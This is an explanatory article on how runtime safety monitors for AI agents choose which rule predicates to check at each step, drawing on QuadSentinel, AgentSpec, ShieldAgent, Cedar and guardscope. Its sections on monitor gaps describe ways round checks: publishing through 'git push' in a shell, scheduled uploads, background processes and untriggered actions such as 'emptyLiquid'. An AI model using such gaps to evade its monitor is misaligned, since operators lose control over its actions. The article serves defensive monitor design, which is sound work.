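# Choosing which safety rules to check at each step of an AI agent's run

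## What a rule check is and what it costs

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running code, sending messages and calling other software. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. A runtime monitor, also called a guardrail or guard, is a second program that inspects each action before it takes effect and can stop it. Many monitors use a written set of safety rules, such as "do not publish secrets" or "ask before sending money to a stranger". A few lines of ordinary code can test some of these rules. Others require judgement, so the monitor has to query a language model, which adds time and expense at every action. Agents can take many actions and rule sets can contain hundreds of rules, so some monitors now check only a few rules at each action.

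### The parts of a check

A coding agent might be asked to tidy a software project and put it online. At step 3 it opens a configuration file that contains an API key, a kind of password that lets software use a paid service. At step 9 it calls a tool named `publish`, which copies its working files, including the key, to a public repository. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains its monitor with a one-step version of this leak, in which the key is the direct argument of the call. The leak is harder to catch when it is spread over several steps, and this is probably closer to how an agent would leak a key by accident.

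A *step* is one tool call or message by the agent, together with what the monitor can see of its context, and a *run* is the whole sequence of steps. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about the current step or state. The example needs two of them: `sensitive_info`, true when the material the agent is handling contains a secret, and `publish_content`, true when the action makes something public. A *rule* is a logical combination of predicates, here

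not (`sensitive_info` and `publish_content`).

The *evaluator* is the code or model that decides whether a predicate is true. A *verdict* is the outcome of a rule or check for one step: allow, deny, ask a person, or unknown.

At step 3 the evaluator finds `sensitive_info` true and `publish_content` false, so the rule holds and the monitor allows the call. At step 9 both predicates are true, so the rule fails and the monitor denies the call. Neither predicate is alarming on its own. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that repairs safety rules from labelled examples, makes the same point about credentials. Reading them is benign and calling an outside service is routine, but reading them and then calling the service may be theft.

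Suppose the monitor's library holds 50 predicates and the monitor can evaluate 5 per step. A *full check* evaluates all 50 at each step, or 450 evaluations over nine steps. The *check budget* allows 45. If the monitor picked its five at random, the chance that they would include the predicates for both halves of the leak at step 9 would be less than one in a hundred. So the monitor has to choose its predicates well, store its results from step 3, or do both.

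Some rule languages build a little selection into every rule. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. One example rule is triggered only when the agent is about to make a bank transfer. It then checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. At steps without a transfer, the condition takes no computation. AgentSpec and AutoSpec also express the same content in the opposite form from the example above: the condition describes the danger, and the rule "fires" when the condition is true.

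### Counting hits and misses

Monitors make two kinds of mistake. They flag safe runs (false alarms) and fail to flag unsafe ones (misses). Ma and colleagues collected 100 recorded runs of a simulated household robot, of which people had labelled 52 unsafe and 48 safe. One method they tried was to show a plain language model five safe and five unsafe examples and then have it classify the runs. They report 9 false alarms and 4 misses, which means the model correctly flagged 48 of the unsafe runs and passed 39 of the safe ones.

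| | Run was unsafe | Run was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 9 |
| Let through | 4 | 39 |

*Recall* is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor blocks, here 48 of 52, or 92%. *Precision* is the share of blocked cases that were unsafe, here 48 of 57, or 84%. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe cases that the monitor blocks, here 9 of 48, or 19%. On the same robot runs, a set of rules written by experts had a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%, so it blocked no safe runs but missed 35 of the 52 unsafe ones. On a second collection, of agents running code, the experts' rules had a recall of 97% but a precision of 54%, so almost half of the cases they blocked were safe.

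Precision depends on how common unsafe runs are in the test. Half of the robot runs were unsafe. If one run in a thousand were unsafe, which is still pessimistic for most office work, the same classifier would raise about 200 false alarms for each unsafe run it caught, with recall and false positive rate unchanged. The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per run, and papers don't always make clear which rate they report. Ma and colleagues count a run as flagged if any rule fires at any point in it. By that count, a monitor that wrongly blocks 2% of safe steps would flag about 17% of safe nine-step runs, if its errors are independent.

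### Predicates for code and predicates for a model

AgentSpec has a predicate that checks whether a command is destructive, such as `rm`, and another that checks whether an obstacle is within a given distance of a car. The first matches text and the second compares two numbers. Every predicate in AutoSpec is a small function of this kind. Ma and colleagues say such rules have "zero inference cost", meaning that no model has to run.

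`publish_content` is nearly of this kind, since the tool's name is enough to check it as long as that tool is the only way to make something public. `sensitive_info` is harder to check. Pattern matching finds a key in a known format, but it misses a password in the middle of a paragraph or a customer's medical history. To catch those, the monitor has to use a model.

A check that takes little compute can still be wrong. Code catches only what its author foresaw. In the worked example in *AutoSpec*, a rule that checks for network calls misses a script that steals credentials, because the script reaches the network through a separate process. A model can misjudge what it checks. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which the model that tracks predicates marks a web search for "dark net markets" as illegal activity, and another in which it mistakes a log file in a temporary folder for a critical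 system file. In the second case, a person later changes the predicate's test from whether the file is critical to system operation to whether it lies outside `/tmp/` and inside `/etc/` or `/boot/`.

That repair removes an ambiguity and also lets the monitor check the rule by comparing file paths instead of calling a model. If a monitor makes too many model calls, it makes sense to look for other rules that can be rewritten this way before designing a scheme for skipping checks.

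### Measured costs

The two kinds of evaluator differ greatly in speed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed six guards on the same simulated household robot, with GPT-4o as its planner, over 300 harmless tasks. The times cover only the guard, not the planner or the simulator. AgentSpec took 0.00 seconds per episode (one attempt at a task). Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, two specialised safety classifiers that make a single model call per check, took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. RoboGuard took 7.59 seconds, MADRA, in which several model instances debate the instruction, took 9.72, and RoboSafe took 22.81.

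The benchmark classes RoboGuard and RoboSafe as rule-based, in the same group as AgentSpec. Their rules are reasonably formal, but both systems also rely on a language model. RoboGuard uses one to adapt the safety rules to each scene, and RoboSafe uses one to reason about every low-level action before the robot performs it. The cost of a check therefore depends on how much of the evaluation a model does, which a buyer can't tell from the label "rule-based".

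AgentSpec added zero overhead, but under five kinds of attack it failed to intervene in 80% of the unsafe episodes on average, compared with 7% for RoboSafe. Their recall was therefore about 20% and 93%. But RoboSafe also stopped 91% of the harmless instructions, compared with 3% for AgentSpec, so much of what it did with its 23 seconds of checking was block instructions indiscriminately. The AgentSpec paper reports much better protection, with its rules preventing over 90% of unsafe executions by code agents and adding overheads "in milliseconds". The two papers agree that AgentSpec's rules add little time but disagree on how well they protect, and they tested different agents against different threats.

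The slowdown also depends on the agent's planning model. Tasks under RoboSafe took 4.45 times as long as without a guard when GPT-4o did the planning, and 20.40 times as long when the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Both ratios include episodes that RoboSafe cut short.

Household robots are a special case, and checks add less overhead for agents that use ordinary software. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small guard model of 4 billion parameters to judge every tool call of a larger agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before execution. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of email, banking and travel tasks whose data may contain hidden malicious instructions. One guard call took 599.9 milliseconds and produced 195.5 tokens, the word fragments that providers usually bill by. At 4.22 calls per task, the guard added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time.

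In the same test, ShieldAgent-THU, another guard model, took 896.3 milliseconds per call. The difference was wider per task than per call because ShieldAgent-THU had 5.86 calls to judge in each task, which took 5.25 seconds, or 12.04% of the time. False alarms probably explain the extra calls. After a block, the agent gets feedback and tries again, which adds steps that the guard must also check. In a separate test of single actions, ShieldAgent-THU recognised only 42% of the safe ones as safe.

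StepGuard judges each step as a whole instead of checking a list of predicates. Yang and colleagues measured a monitor that checks five predicates per step, chosen by relevance. They used it to guard Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents, on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious agent tasks with harmless counterparts. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did the routine guard work, and the larger GPT-4o reviewed each denial. The table gives the added tokens and time as multiples of what the unguarded agent used, which was 3.9 million tokens and 10,699 seconds.

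| Guard | Extra tokens | Token overhead | Extra time | Time overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuadSentinel | 3.7 million | 0.95x | 3,550 s | 0.33x |
| ShieldAgent | 7.3 million | 1.86x | 6,640 s | 0.62x |
| GuardAgent | 10.4 million | 2.66x | 13,302 s | 1.24x |

ShieldAgent, a different system from ShieldAgent-THU, looks up the rules for the current action and runs formal checks on them. GuardAgent writes and runs new checking code, and Yang and colleagues attribute its delay to this.

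QuadSentinel nearly doubles the number of tokens but adds only a third to the time, because its components read a lot of context and write very little, and models read much faster than they write. A monitor's overhead can therefore look quite different in tokens than in seconds. StepGuard's 7.24% is a share of the total, including the guard, and equals about 0.08x on the table's scale. QuadSentinel's 0.33x equals about 25% of the total. These figures don't show which monitor has the lower overhead in general, because the agents, tasks and models all differ.

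The table cannot show whether selecting predicates saves work, though Yang and colleagues take the low overhead as confirmation that it does. The table compares three whole systems that differ in much more than selection, and it has no row for QuadSentinel with selection switched off. Yang and colleagues ran that version, evaluating every predicate at every step, but they report only its accuracy, so how much time selection saved is unknown.

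### How large rule sets are, and when to check everything

AutoSpec uses 16 to 24 predicates per domain. Yang and colleagues say that five predicates make up 10% of QuadSentinel's library, which implies a total of about 50. They also report that ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of 256 tasks in business web applications, has 646 policy templates. That number is only a rough guide to how many questions a monitor would face, because a template is not a predicate and several rules can share one predicate. Code could also rule out many of the questions at once by checking which application is open, since a rule about GitLab doesn't apply to a step in a customer database.

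If code can evaluate every predicate, there is no need to choose which rules to check. AutoSpec's two dozen functions can all run at every step, and so could several hundred.

The second case is less obvious. A monitor can put many predicates into one model call and get all the answers back together, and QuadSentinel does this with its five. Yang and colleagues model the time for one step as

T = T_index(m, k) + t_LLM(n + k),

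where m is the number of predicates in the library, k the number evaluated, and n the length of the agent's message or action. The first term is the search for relevant predicates and the second is the model call. The number of predicates enters the model call only as an addition to its length. Suppose the interaction takes 2,000 tokens and each predicate 20. Five predicates make an input of 2,100 tokens, and all 50 make one of 3,000. Even on their pessimistic assumption that time grows with the square of the length, the full check costs about twice as much as the selective one. It does not cost ten times as much.

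Yang and colleagues write that evaluating all predicates at every step is "computationally intractable". That is clearly too strong for a library of 50, since they evaluated all 50 at every step themselves. The case for checking only some rules is stronger with 646 policies, because at 20 tokens each the list alone would add about 13,000 tokens to every step. Yang and colleagues also argue that a short list makes the monitor more accurate, which belongs with the evidence on the harm from skipping checks.

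Checking each predicate in a separate call can be much slower than checking them together. Some predicates need their own evidence, such as the contents of a file or the result of a database lookup, and a designer may also want each answer to be independent of the others. At StepGuard's speed of 0.6 seconds per call, 50 consecutive calls take 30 seconds per step, or four and a half minutes over nine steps. Five calls take 3 seconds per step. These estimates are high because a bare yes or no would be quicker than StepGuard's written explanations. Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost.

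The limit of 5 predicates out of 50 makes sense when a model has to judge most of the library, each judgement needs its own call, and the operator will accept about three seconds of delay per step. A builder who can remove any of these conditions, by rewriting predicates as code or batching the questions, should do that first and may no longer need to choose which predicates to check.

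## Fixing the checks that may never be skipped

A monitor with a limited budget can skip many checks without risk. A rule about bank transfers doesn't apply when the agent renames a file, and a line of code can determine this before any model runs. When the agent does make a transfer, the monitor should always evaluate the predicates in that rule, regardless of what else it has to check. Before the agent starts, a builder can use the rules to work out which predicates matter for each kind of action. The *must-check set* for a kind of action is the set of predicates that the monitor must evaluate whenever the agent takes that kind of action.

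### When skipping a rule loses nothing

In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues write each rule as a trigger, a check and an enforcement. Some triggering events are general, such as any action by the agent, a change in the state of its surroundings or the end of its task. Others are specific to one domain, such as a robot pouring a liquid, a car detecting a red light or a coding agent running Python. A rule fires when its event occurs and all its predicates are true. The monitor then stops the agent, asks the user, runs a substitute action or has the agent's own model reconsider.

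With e for the event and p for the predicates, a rule fires when

e and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ

is true. If e is false, the whole expression is false whatever the predicates are, so evaluating them cannot change the result. The same holds if any one of the predicates is false. Now suppose that the monitor denies a step whenever at least one rule fires. Removing a rule that doesn't fire leaves that decision as it was, and so does removing a hundred such rules. This gives a simple soundness condition: skipping a rule loses nothing if the monitor has established that a condition the rule requires is false at this step.

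To skip a rule because a condition is false, the monitor has to establish that the rule requires that condition and that it is false at the current step. If a rule forbids secrets in anything the agent publishes or emails, a step that publishes nothing may still break the rule by sending an email, so the monitor has to rule out both. An earlier value isn't enough, since a predicate that was false at step 8 may be true at step 9. Nor is a low score from top-k selection, which usually ranks predicates by how similar their wording is to the agent's action. A low score makes a rule less likely to apply but doesn't show that it can't.

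The guarantee is only that the selective monitor gives the same result as a full check, so it will wrongly allow any step that a full check would wrongly allow.

### A proof from access control

Software that controls access to data has the same problem, because it has thousands of policies and must make a decision at every request. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing such policies, and its developers have proved that their method of skipping policies is correct.

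A Cedar policy permits or forbids requests. Its *scope* specifies which user, action and resource it applies to, and optional conditions add further tests. For example, one policy for a to-do list application forbids interns from creating lists. Its scope requires a user on the interns' team, the action `CreateList` and the application itself as the resource. A request to read an existing list has a different resource, so the policy cannot apply and Cedar leaves it out of the *slice*, the subset of policies it evaluates for that request.

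Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. A policy of either type has no effect on the decision if its scope doesn't match the request, so the soundness condition covers both types. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The paper also reports a proof that the slice gives the same decision as the full set of policies for a given request and data.

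The proof covers only the Lean model. The production code is written in Rust, and the developers test it against the model on millions of random inputs. This and other random testing found 21 bugs in Cedar's components. Their list of test targets has no separate entry for slicing, so the evidence for slicing is weaker for the production code than for the model.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) reports that slicing made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average for policies written from templates. The time saved is tiny, because the Rust version takes about 10 microseconds per decision in the developers' random tests. By comparison, an agent monitor that avoids a model call saves over half a second at StepGuard's speed.

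Matching rules to a request is easier in Cedar than in an agent monitor. Each Cedar request already names the user, action and resource, so code can compare them exactly with a policy's scope. The proof takes the request as given and doesn't cover whether the application then does exactly what the request described.

### ShieldAgent's circuits

ShieldAgent, one of the guards that Yang and colleagues compared with theirs, builds a similar index from ordinary policy documents. In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) first use GPT-4o to extract individual policies from a text such as GitLab's staff handbook, each with its definitions, scope and source reference. The model then translates the policies into logical rules. One GitLab policy becomes the rule that if data is confidential and the user has not authorised the action, the agent must not delete the data. In this rule, `delete_data`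 is an *action predicate*, while the predicates for confidentiality and authorisation are *state predicates*. Every rule that constrains an action contains at least one action predicate.

GPT-4o then refines the rules by rewriting any that are inaccurate, impossible to observe or made of several rules. It can start with the vaguest, and ShieldAgent estimates a rule's vagueness from how similar the wording of its predicates is to that of other predicates. GPT-4o also merges near-duplicates. It alternates between rewriting and merging until nothing changes or the rewriting budget runs out.

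ShieldAgent then links state predicates that occur in the same rule or have similar wording, and divides them into clusters. If a rule has predicates in two clusters, ShieldAgent merges the clusters. An action's *circuit* consists of every cluster of rules in which at least one rule mentions that action. The circuit also has a learned weight for each rule, which matters when verdicts conflict. At run time, ShieldAgent identifies the action, looks up its circuit and evaluates only the predicates in it.

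For rules that constrain actions, this satisfies the soundness condition. The GitLab rule can only fail when the agent deletes data, so the circuit for buying a product can omit it. Because an action receives whole clusters, its circuit may include rules that don't mention it. These add extra checks but don't cause any required check to be skipped. The published procedure may miss outright bans, such as "never delete data", because it groups rules by their state predicates and, read literally, never assigns a rule that has none. An implementer would have to add those rules separately.

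Chen and colleagues report that ShieldAgent needs 64.7% fewer queries and 58.2% less time. The figures come from their own benchmark of recorded web-agent runs and match a comparison with rule traverse, a method that prompts GPT-4o about each rule in turn. The table averages their results for two kinds of attack.

| Method | GPT-4o queries per run | Seconds per run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole policy | 1 | 6.5 | 75% |
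| Rule traverse | 29.3 | 77.7 | 82% |
| GuardAgent | 14.2 | 60.5 | 83% |
| ShieldAgent | 10.4 | 32.5 | 91% |

The savings over GuardAgent are smaller, at 27% of the queries and 46% of the time. ShieldAgent is five times slower than a single prompt containing the whole policy and makes ten times as many queries, but it is far more accurate.

Skipping rules also accounts for only part of the difference from rule traverse. The count covers queries to commercial models such as GPT-4o, but ShieldAgent does some of its checking with two small models that Chen and colleagues trained. It also reuses plans from earlier successful checks. The results don't separate these savings from those of the circuits, or show what circuits would save with a very large rule set. The benchmark has 1,080 rules, but rule traverse made only about 30 queries per run, so it probably checked a much shorter list each time.

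### The must-check set for `publish`

QuadSentinel builds its must-check sets from a *dependency graph*, which links each kind of tool call to the predicates in the rules that govern it. Yang and colleagues construct the graph before the agent runs. When the agent calls a tool, the monitor looks up the linked predicates and adds them to the ones that top-k selection picked.

In the running example, suppose that the library contains these rules:

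- not (`sensitive_info` and `publish_content`)
- not (`personal_data` and `publish_content` and not `consent_given`)
- not (`is_delete` and `target_is_critical`)

The first and third rules come from QuadSentinel, and the second is invented. The builder looks for rules that a call to `publish` can break. The call makes `publish_content` true, so the first two qualify, and the graph links `publish` to all four of their predicates. Only a deletion can break the third rule, so the builder leaves it out. At step 9, code can set `publish_content` from the tool's name, but a model has to judge `sensitive_info`, `personal_data` and `consent_given`. Those three checks take three of the five places in the budget, leaving two for the highest-ranked of the other checks.

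The must-check set determines what the monitor checks at step 9, but not whether it has the evidence it needs. The call shows only that the agent is publishing its working files. A monitor that can open those files may find the key, but one that sees only the call depends on having detected the key at step 3. The soundness condition let the monitor skip `sensitive_info` at that step, because no publishing rule could fire there.

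The condition protects each step separately, which isn't enough for a rule whose two halves come true at different steps. The builder can fix this by also linking the file-reading tool to `sensitive_info`, so that the monitor evaluates it whenever the agent might read a secret. This catches the leak and, if the agent reads four files in the run, adds four evaluations, for a total of seven out of a budget of 45.

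Must-check sets can be larger than this. Yang and colleagues describe no upper limit on their size, so the set for a tool covered by many rules could exceed the budget by itself. It is also unknown how much the must-check set contributes in practice. Yang and colleagues tested QuadSentinel with several other components removed, but never with the must-check set removed, and their notes on predicate selection in the experiments mention only the similarity search.

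### Publishing without `publish`

The agent can also put the files online without calling `publish`, by running `git push` in a shell, a tool that carries out any text command. The graph lists `publish` but has no link from the shell to the publishing rules, so the monitor treats `publish_content` as false and skips those rules. It has established only that the agent isn't calling a tool named `publish`, which doesn't rule out publishing by other means. In a full check, a model would have read the command and probably recognised it as publishing. The proof of the soundness condition is still valid, but its premise is false here.

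Yang and colleagues accordingly claim only that the must-check set ensures safety for "known tool dependencies". One of their examples resembles the shell case. An agent writes a script that prints its environment variables, which often contain keys, and passes the script to a tool called `ExecuteCode`. QuadSentinel reads the script and blocks the call. To do so, it has to select the right predicates, either through the graph or by similarity, for a tool whose name reveals almost nothing. The example doesn't make clear which method selected them.

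In another reported case, an agent creates thousands of empty files and QuadSentinel allows it because the library has no predicate for exhausting a computer's resources. Even a full check would have allowed it, so the remedy is a new rule rather than a better method of selection.

A `git push` command at least reaches the monitor, but some actions never do. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect and eight options for placing a control, one of which is to have none. They worked out by analysis which paths each placement can check. In their terms, the *harness* is the program that runs the agent's model and carries out its tool calls, a *gateway* sits between the harness and outside tool servers, and the *kernel* is the core of the operating system.

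| Placement | Paths always checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 | Content of the tool calls it relays |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1, and 1 blocked | As above |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 blocked | As above |
| Permission system of the harness | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
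| Permission system plus gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

Toyoda and colleagues put AgentSpec in the second-to-last row, based on its documentation. Five paths escape every placement except the kernel, even when the other placements are combined. One is handing a job to the computer's scheduler. An agent could schedule an upload for midnight, and the upload itself would never pass the monitor. Another is a background process that keeps running after the tool call has ended. A kernel control monitors far more activity, but only as low-level events. It could record that a program connected to a server but couldn't detect whether the upload contained an API key, so it can't evaluate `sensitive_info`.

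These counts are mostly predictions, because the 15 test actions exercised only four of the 15 paths: two kinds of tool-server call, direct network connections, and operations such as file writes that the harness process performs itself. Toyoda and colleagues replayed fixed actions, with no model choosing them, and compared each control's log with an independent record from the kernel. Together, a permission system and a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

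Toyoda and colleagues conclude that the runs confirmed their analysis for the actions tested. This is fair for the placements outside the kernel, but ActPlane, the one kernel control they ran, checked only seven of the 15 actions. It missed all the tool calls, although the analysis says that a control in the kernel can check those paths. They attribute this to the kernel events that ActPlane monitors. The figure of 13 is therefore an upper limit for kernel controls.

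"Checked" is also a narrow term in this work, meaning that the action passed a point where the control could evaluate it. The `git push` command counts as checked if the harness passes it to a policy engine, even if the engine then looks up the wrong rules. A monitor therefore has two separate requirements, good coverage of paths and a good dependency graph.

### Broad and narrow triggers

One response to the shell problem is to trigger the publishing rules on every shell command as well as on `publish`. There is little reason not to when the predicates are code, because checking them adds little delay. AgentSpec's event for coding agents covers any use of Python, and evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average.

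When a rule's trigger is broad, only its predicates can separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, and it tried to run Python 422 times. The rules stopped 333 of these attempts, and on inspection the researchers judged 58 of those (17%) to be harmless. All the requests were risky, so these figures don't measure how often the same rules would interrupt ordinary work.

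Narrow triggers interrupt less but are easier to get around. One AgentSpec rule, triggered by the action `pour`, stops a robot from pouring liquid onto anything that shouldn't get wet. It covers 96 of the risky scenarios in the researchers' collection. But the robot can also perform `emptyLiquid`, which wouldn't trigger the rule and could presumably also ruin a laptop.

Triggering many rules at a step takes a lot of computation when their predicates need a model. Suppose the agent uses the shell at six of its nine steps. Triggering the publishing rules each time takes four model evaluations per shell step, because `publish_content` now needs a model too. That is 24 evaluations, and it leaves one place per shell step for all other predicates. A shell can also delete files, send messages and spend money. If the builder links it to every rule it could break, the shell's must-check set grows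 towards the whole library of 50 predicates, or 300 evaluations over the six steps. Selection then saves very few evaluations for a coding agent, which may work mostly through the shell.

Code can recover some of this by sorting the commands first. To meet the soundness condition, it needs a list of commands that cannot publish anything, and the monitor has to run the full must-check set for all others. A list of dangerous commands such as `git push` and `curl` is not enough, because the monitor would treat every command missing from it as harmless without having established that. The list of safe commands can include a plain `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, but not a command that runs a project's tests, since the tests can contain any code.

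AgentSpec's handwritten rules use this safer kind of list for trusted websites and for objects that may get wet. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write the rules for coding agents, some of those rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples and missed similar ones.

The builder can also close the other routes. In the *guardscope* runs, blocking direct network access stopped both direct connections that the workload attempted, as the kernel record confirmed. If the agent's whole machine can reach the outside only through `publish`, a step that does not call `publish` cannot put anything online, so the narrow trigger is sound for the publishing rules. This makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer download software packages or read documentation on the web. Each address that the builder opens for these purposes is another possible way out and needs its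 own entry in the dependency graph.

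## Ranking the remaining checks

After including the must-check set, the monitor fills the rest of the budget from the remaining predicates. At step 9 of the running example, there are two places left and 46 other predicates to choose from. QuadSentinel fills such places with the predicates whose wording is most similar to the step's. This method is easy to build, but a predicate can closely resemble the step and still be a poor use of the budget.

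### What makes a check worth its cost

A check helps only if its result can change the monitor's decision. The benefit also depends on how bad the wrong decision would have been. A builder can therefore describe each predicate p with three numbers:

- w(p), the harm weight, or how much damage a wrong decision about p would cause
- q(p), the probability that evaluating p changes the decision at this step
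- c(p), the cost of the evaluation in tokens, seconds or money

If B is the budget left over, the monitor should choose the set S of predicates that maximises

the sum of w(p) × q(p) over S, with the sum of c(p) over S no greater than B.

Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit.

The probability q(p) differs from the probability that p is true. For example, when the agent calls `publish`, code has already established that `publish_content` is true, so asking a model about it cannot change the decision.

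Suppose an agent is about to email a customer a summary with a spreadsheet attached, and the remaining budget is 5. Four predicates are candidates, with invented figures:

- A: the message has an unprofessional tone
- B: the message promises a delivery date
- C: the attachment contains another customer's data
- D: the agent is following an instruction hidden in a document it read

| Predicate | Similarity | Weight | Probability | Cost | Value (weight × probability) | Value per unit of cost |
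|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.75 | 1 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.40 | 10 | 0.10 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.35 | 5 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ranking by similarity selects A and B, which both concern the text of the email. They use the whole budget of 5 and have a total value of 0.50. Ranking by value per unit of budget selects D and then C, which also use the whole budget but have a total value of 1.30. No other set that fits the budget has a higher total value. Checking C would change the decision only one time in ten, but the harm it prevents is ten times as large as for A or B. C scores low on similarity because the wording of an email reveals little about what is in the spreadsheet.

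### When greedy choice fails

A greedy method picks the check with the most value per unit of budget, then keeps adding the next best check that still fits. To see why this usually works well, suppose the monitor could run a fraction of a check. Filling the budget in greedy order would then be optimal, because moving any part of the budget to a lower-ranked check would yield less value. The best set of whole checks can't be worth more than this, so the greedy set of whole checks falls short of the best one by less than the value of the first check that didn't fit. This loss is small if the budget covers dozens of small checks, and zero if all checks use the same amount of budget.

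The loss can be large when just a few checks can use up the budget. With a budget of 4 instead of 5, the greedy method takes D, skips C, which no longer fits, and takes A, for a total value of 0.60. C alone would fill the budget and is worth 1.00. A simple repair is to keep either the greedy set or the single most valuable check that fits the budget, whichever is worth more. This always achieves at least half the best possible value, because the greedy set and the first check that didn't fit are together worth at least as much as the best set.

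A monitor with 50 predicates can find the best set to check exactly, without approximating. If each predicate uses a small whole number of budget units, a program can add the predicates one at a time and keep a table of the best value for each budget up to 5. That takes about 250 comparisons, far less computation than a model call.

A more serious problem is that adding up the values of single predicates ignores predicates that matter only in combination. The rule against publishing secrets fails only if `sensitive_info` and `publish_content` are both true. Suppose neither has been evaluated and the monitor treats unknown predicates as false. Evaluating one alone can't change the decision, so each has a value of zero and the greedy method selects neither, although evaluating both might prevent the leak. Solving the knapsack problem exactly doesn't fix this, because it uses the same values.

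The builder can avoid this by ranking rules instead of predicates. The work needed to check a rule is then the total work of evaluating its predicates that are still unknown. Because rules share predicates, choosing one rule can reduce the work needed for another, so the program has to update the ranking after each choice.

### Where the numbers come from

The operator can set the weights when writing the rules. Only their ratios matter, so a scale from 1 to 10 is enough. The operator can get the time and compute each check takes from logs. The probability that a check changes the decision is the hardest to obtain, because it requires comparing the monitor's decision with the one it would have made without the check.

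One way to find out whether reasoning improves a verdict is to generate verdicts with and without it and compare them. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a guard model that judges users' inputs against a list of policies. The model gives a verdict on every policy but writes out its reasoning only for policies that it predicts will be hard. Whenever the model reasons during training, the training program also samples a verdict without reasoning and compares both verdicts with the correct answer. The reward is 1.5 if the reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, −1.25 if it reversed a correct one and −0.75 if both verdicts were wrong. If both were right, the reward is 1.0 for a hard policy and 0.8 for an easy one.

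A builder can log the same outcomes for predicates by running extra evaluations on a sample of steps and counting how often each predicate changes the decision. The objective above lacks the penalty for reversing a correct verdict, so it counts every changed decision as an improvement. But an evaluator that makes mistakes will sometimes turn a correct "allow" into a false alarm. Suppose two-thirds of the decisions changed by predicate A are false alarms, and a false alarm does half as much harm as a miss. The value of A is then 0.10 × 1 − 0.20 × 0.5, which is zero instead of 0.30, and the monitor should not evaluate it.

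Kazemi Rad and colleagues report that, on policies it had not seen in training, AdaGuard had an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 86.6% without reasoning and 88.2% when it reasoned about every policy. It also scored 88.2% when it chose whether to reason. Averaged over all their tests, each input took 2.64 seconds without reasoning, 11.55 seconds with reasoning about every policy, and 7.45 seconds when the model chose. On balance, the extra reasoning changed few verdicts, and the model could skip some of it without lowering its score.

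The saving was only about a third, even though Kazemi Rad and colleagues labelled just roughly 15% of the training pairs as hard. One likely reason is that their reward penalizes skipping a hard policy most heavily, so the model learned to reason more often than necessary. That is probably the right bias for a safety monitor, but it limits how much selection can save.

### QuadSentinel's similarity search

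QuadSentinel doesn't estimate any of these probabilities. Before the agent runs, it converts the definition of each predicate into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Yang and colleagues used an embedding model from OpenAI and stored the results in an index. At each step, the monitor then does the following:

1. It computes the embedding of the agent's message or action.
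2. It searches the index for the k predicates with the nearest embeddings. In the experiments, k was 5.
3. It adds the must-check set.
4. It sends all the selected predicates to GPT-4o-mini in one call, along with recent observations. The prompt tells the model to change a value only if the newest observation gives clear evidence, and to return only the values that change.
5. It updates those values and tests the rules.

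The index is a graph that links each embedding to some of its neighbours and has sparser layers on top for longer jumps. A search begins in the top layer and keeps moving to the linked neighbour closest to the step's embedding. When no neighbour is closer than the current one, the search drops down a layer. This is fast even with millions of entries, but it can miss the nearest ones. A library of 50 entries doesn't need the index, since a program can compute all 50 similarities exactly in well under a millisecond.

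Yang and colleagues present their formula for the cost of a step, the search time plus the time for the model call, as a theorem. The proof only has to add the two terms, so the result depends on the assumptions:

- The time for a model call grows at most with the square of the length of its input.
- The time for a search grows roughly with k × log m, where m is the size of the library, and the monitor builds the index in advance.
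- The number of selected predicates grows no faster than the length of the interaction.

Because search time grows logarithmically with the number of predicates, searching 5,000 should take about twice as long as searching 50. Under these assumptions, the time for a step grows at the same rate as the time for a single model call on the interaction alone, however large the library is.

The sum includes only the k predicates from the search, so a large must-check set would make the call longer than the theorem's bound. It also leaves out computing the step's embedding and the other model calls that QuadSentinel makes to assess the agent's threat level and review denials.

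The theorem also doesn't show that selection is worthwhile for a library of 50. If 50 is small compared with the length of the interaction, the third assumption applies to the whole library as well as the selected five, and checking all 50 has the same rate of growth as checking five. Yang and colleagues also measured the overhead with only one library, but showing how overhead grows with the number of predicates requires measurements at several library sizes.

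### Setting every weight to 1

Yang and colleagues mention a safety weight and a cost for each predicate, but set both to 1 throughout their experiments. The objective then reduces to choosing the k predicates most likely to change the decision. Using a similarity search instead also assumes that the predicates most similar to the step are the most likely to change the decision.

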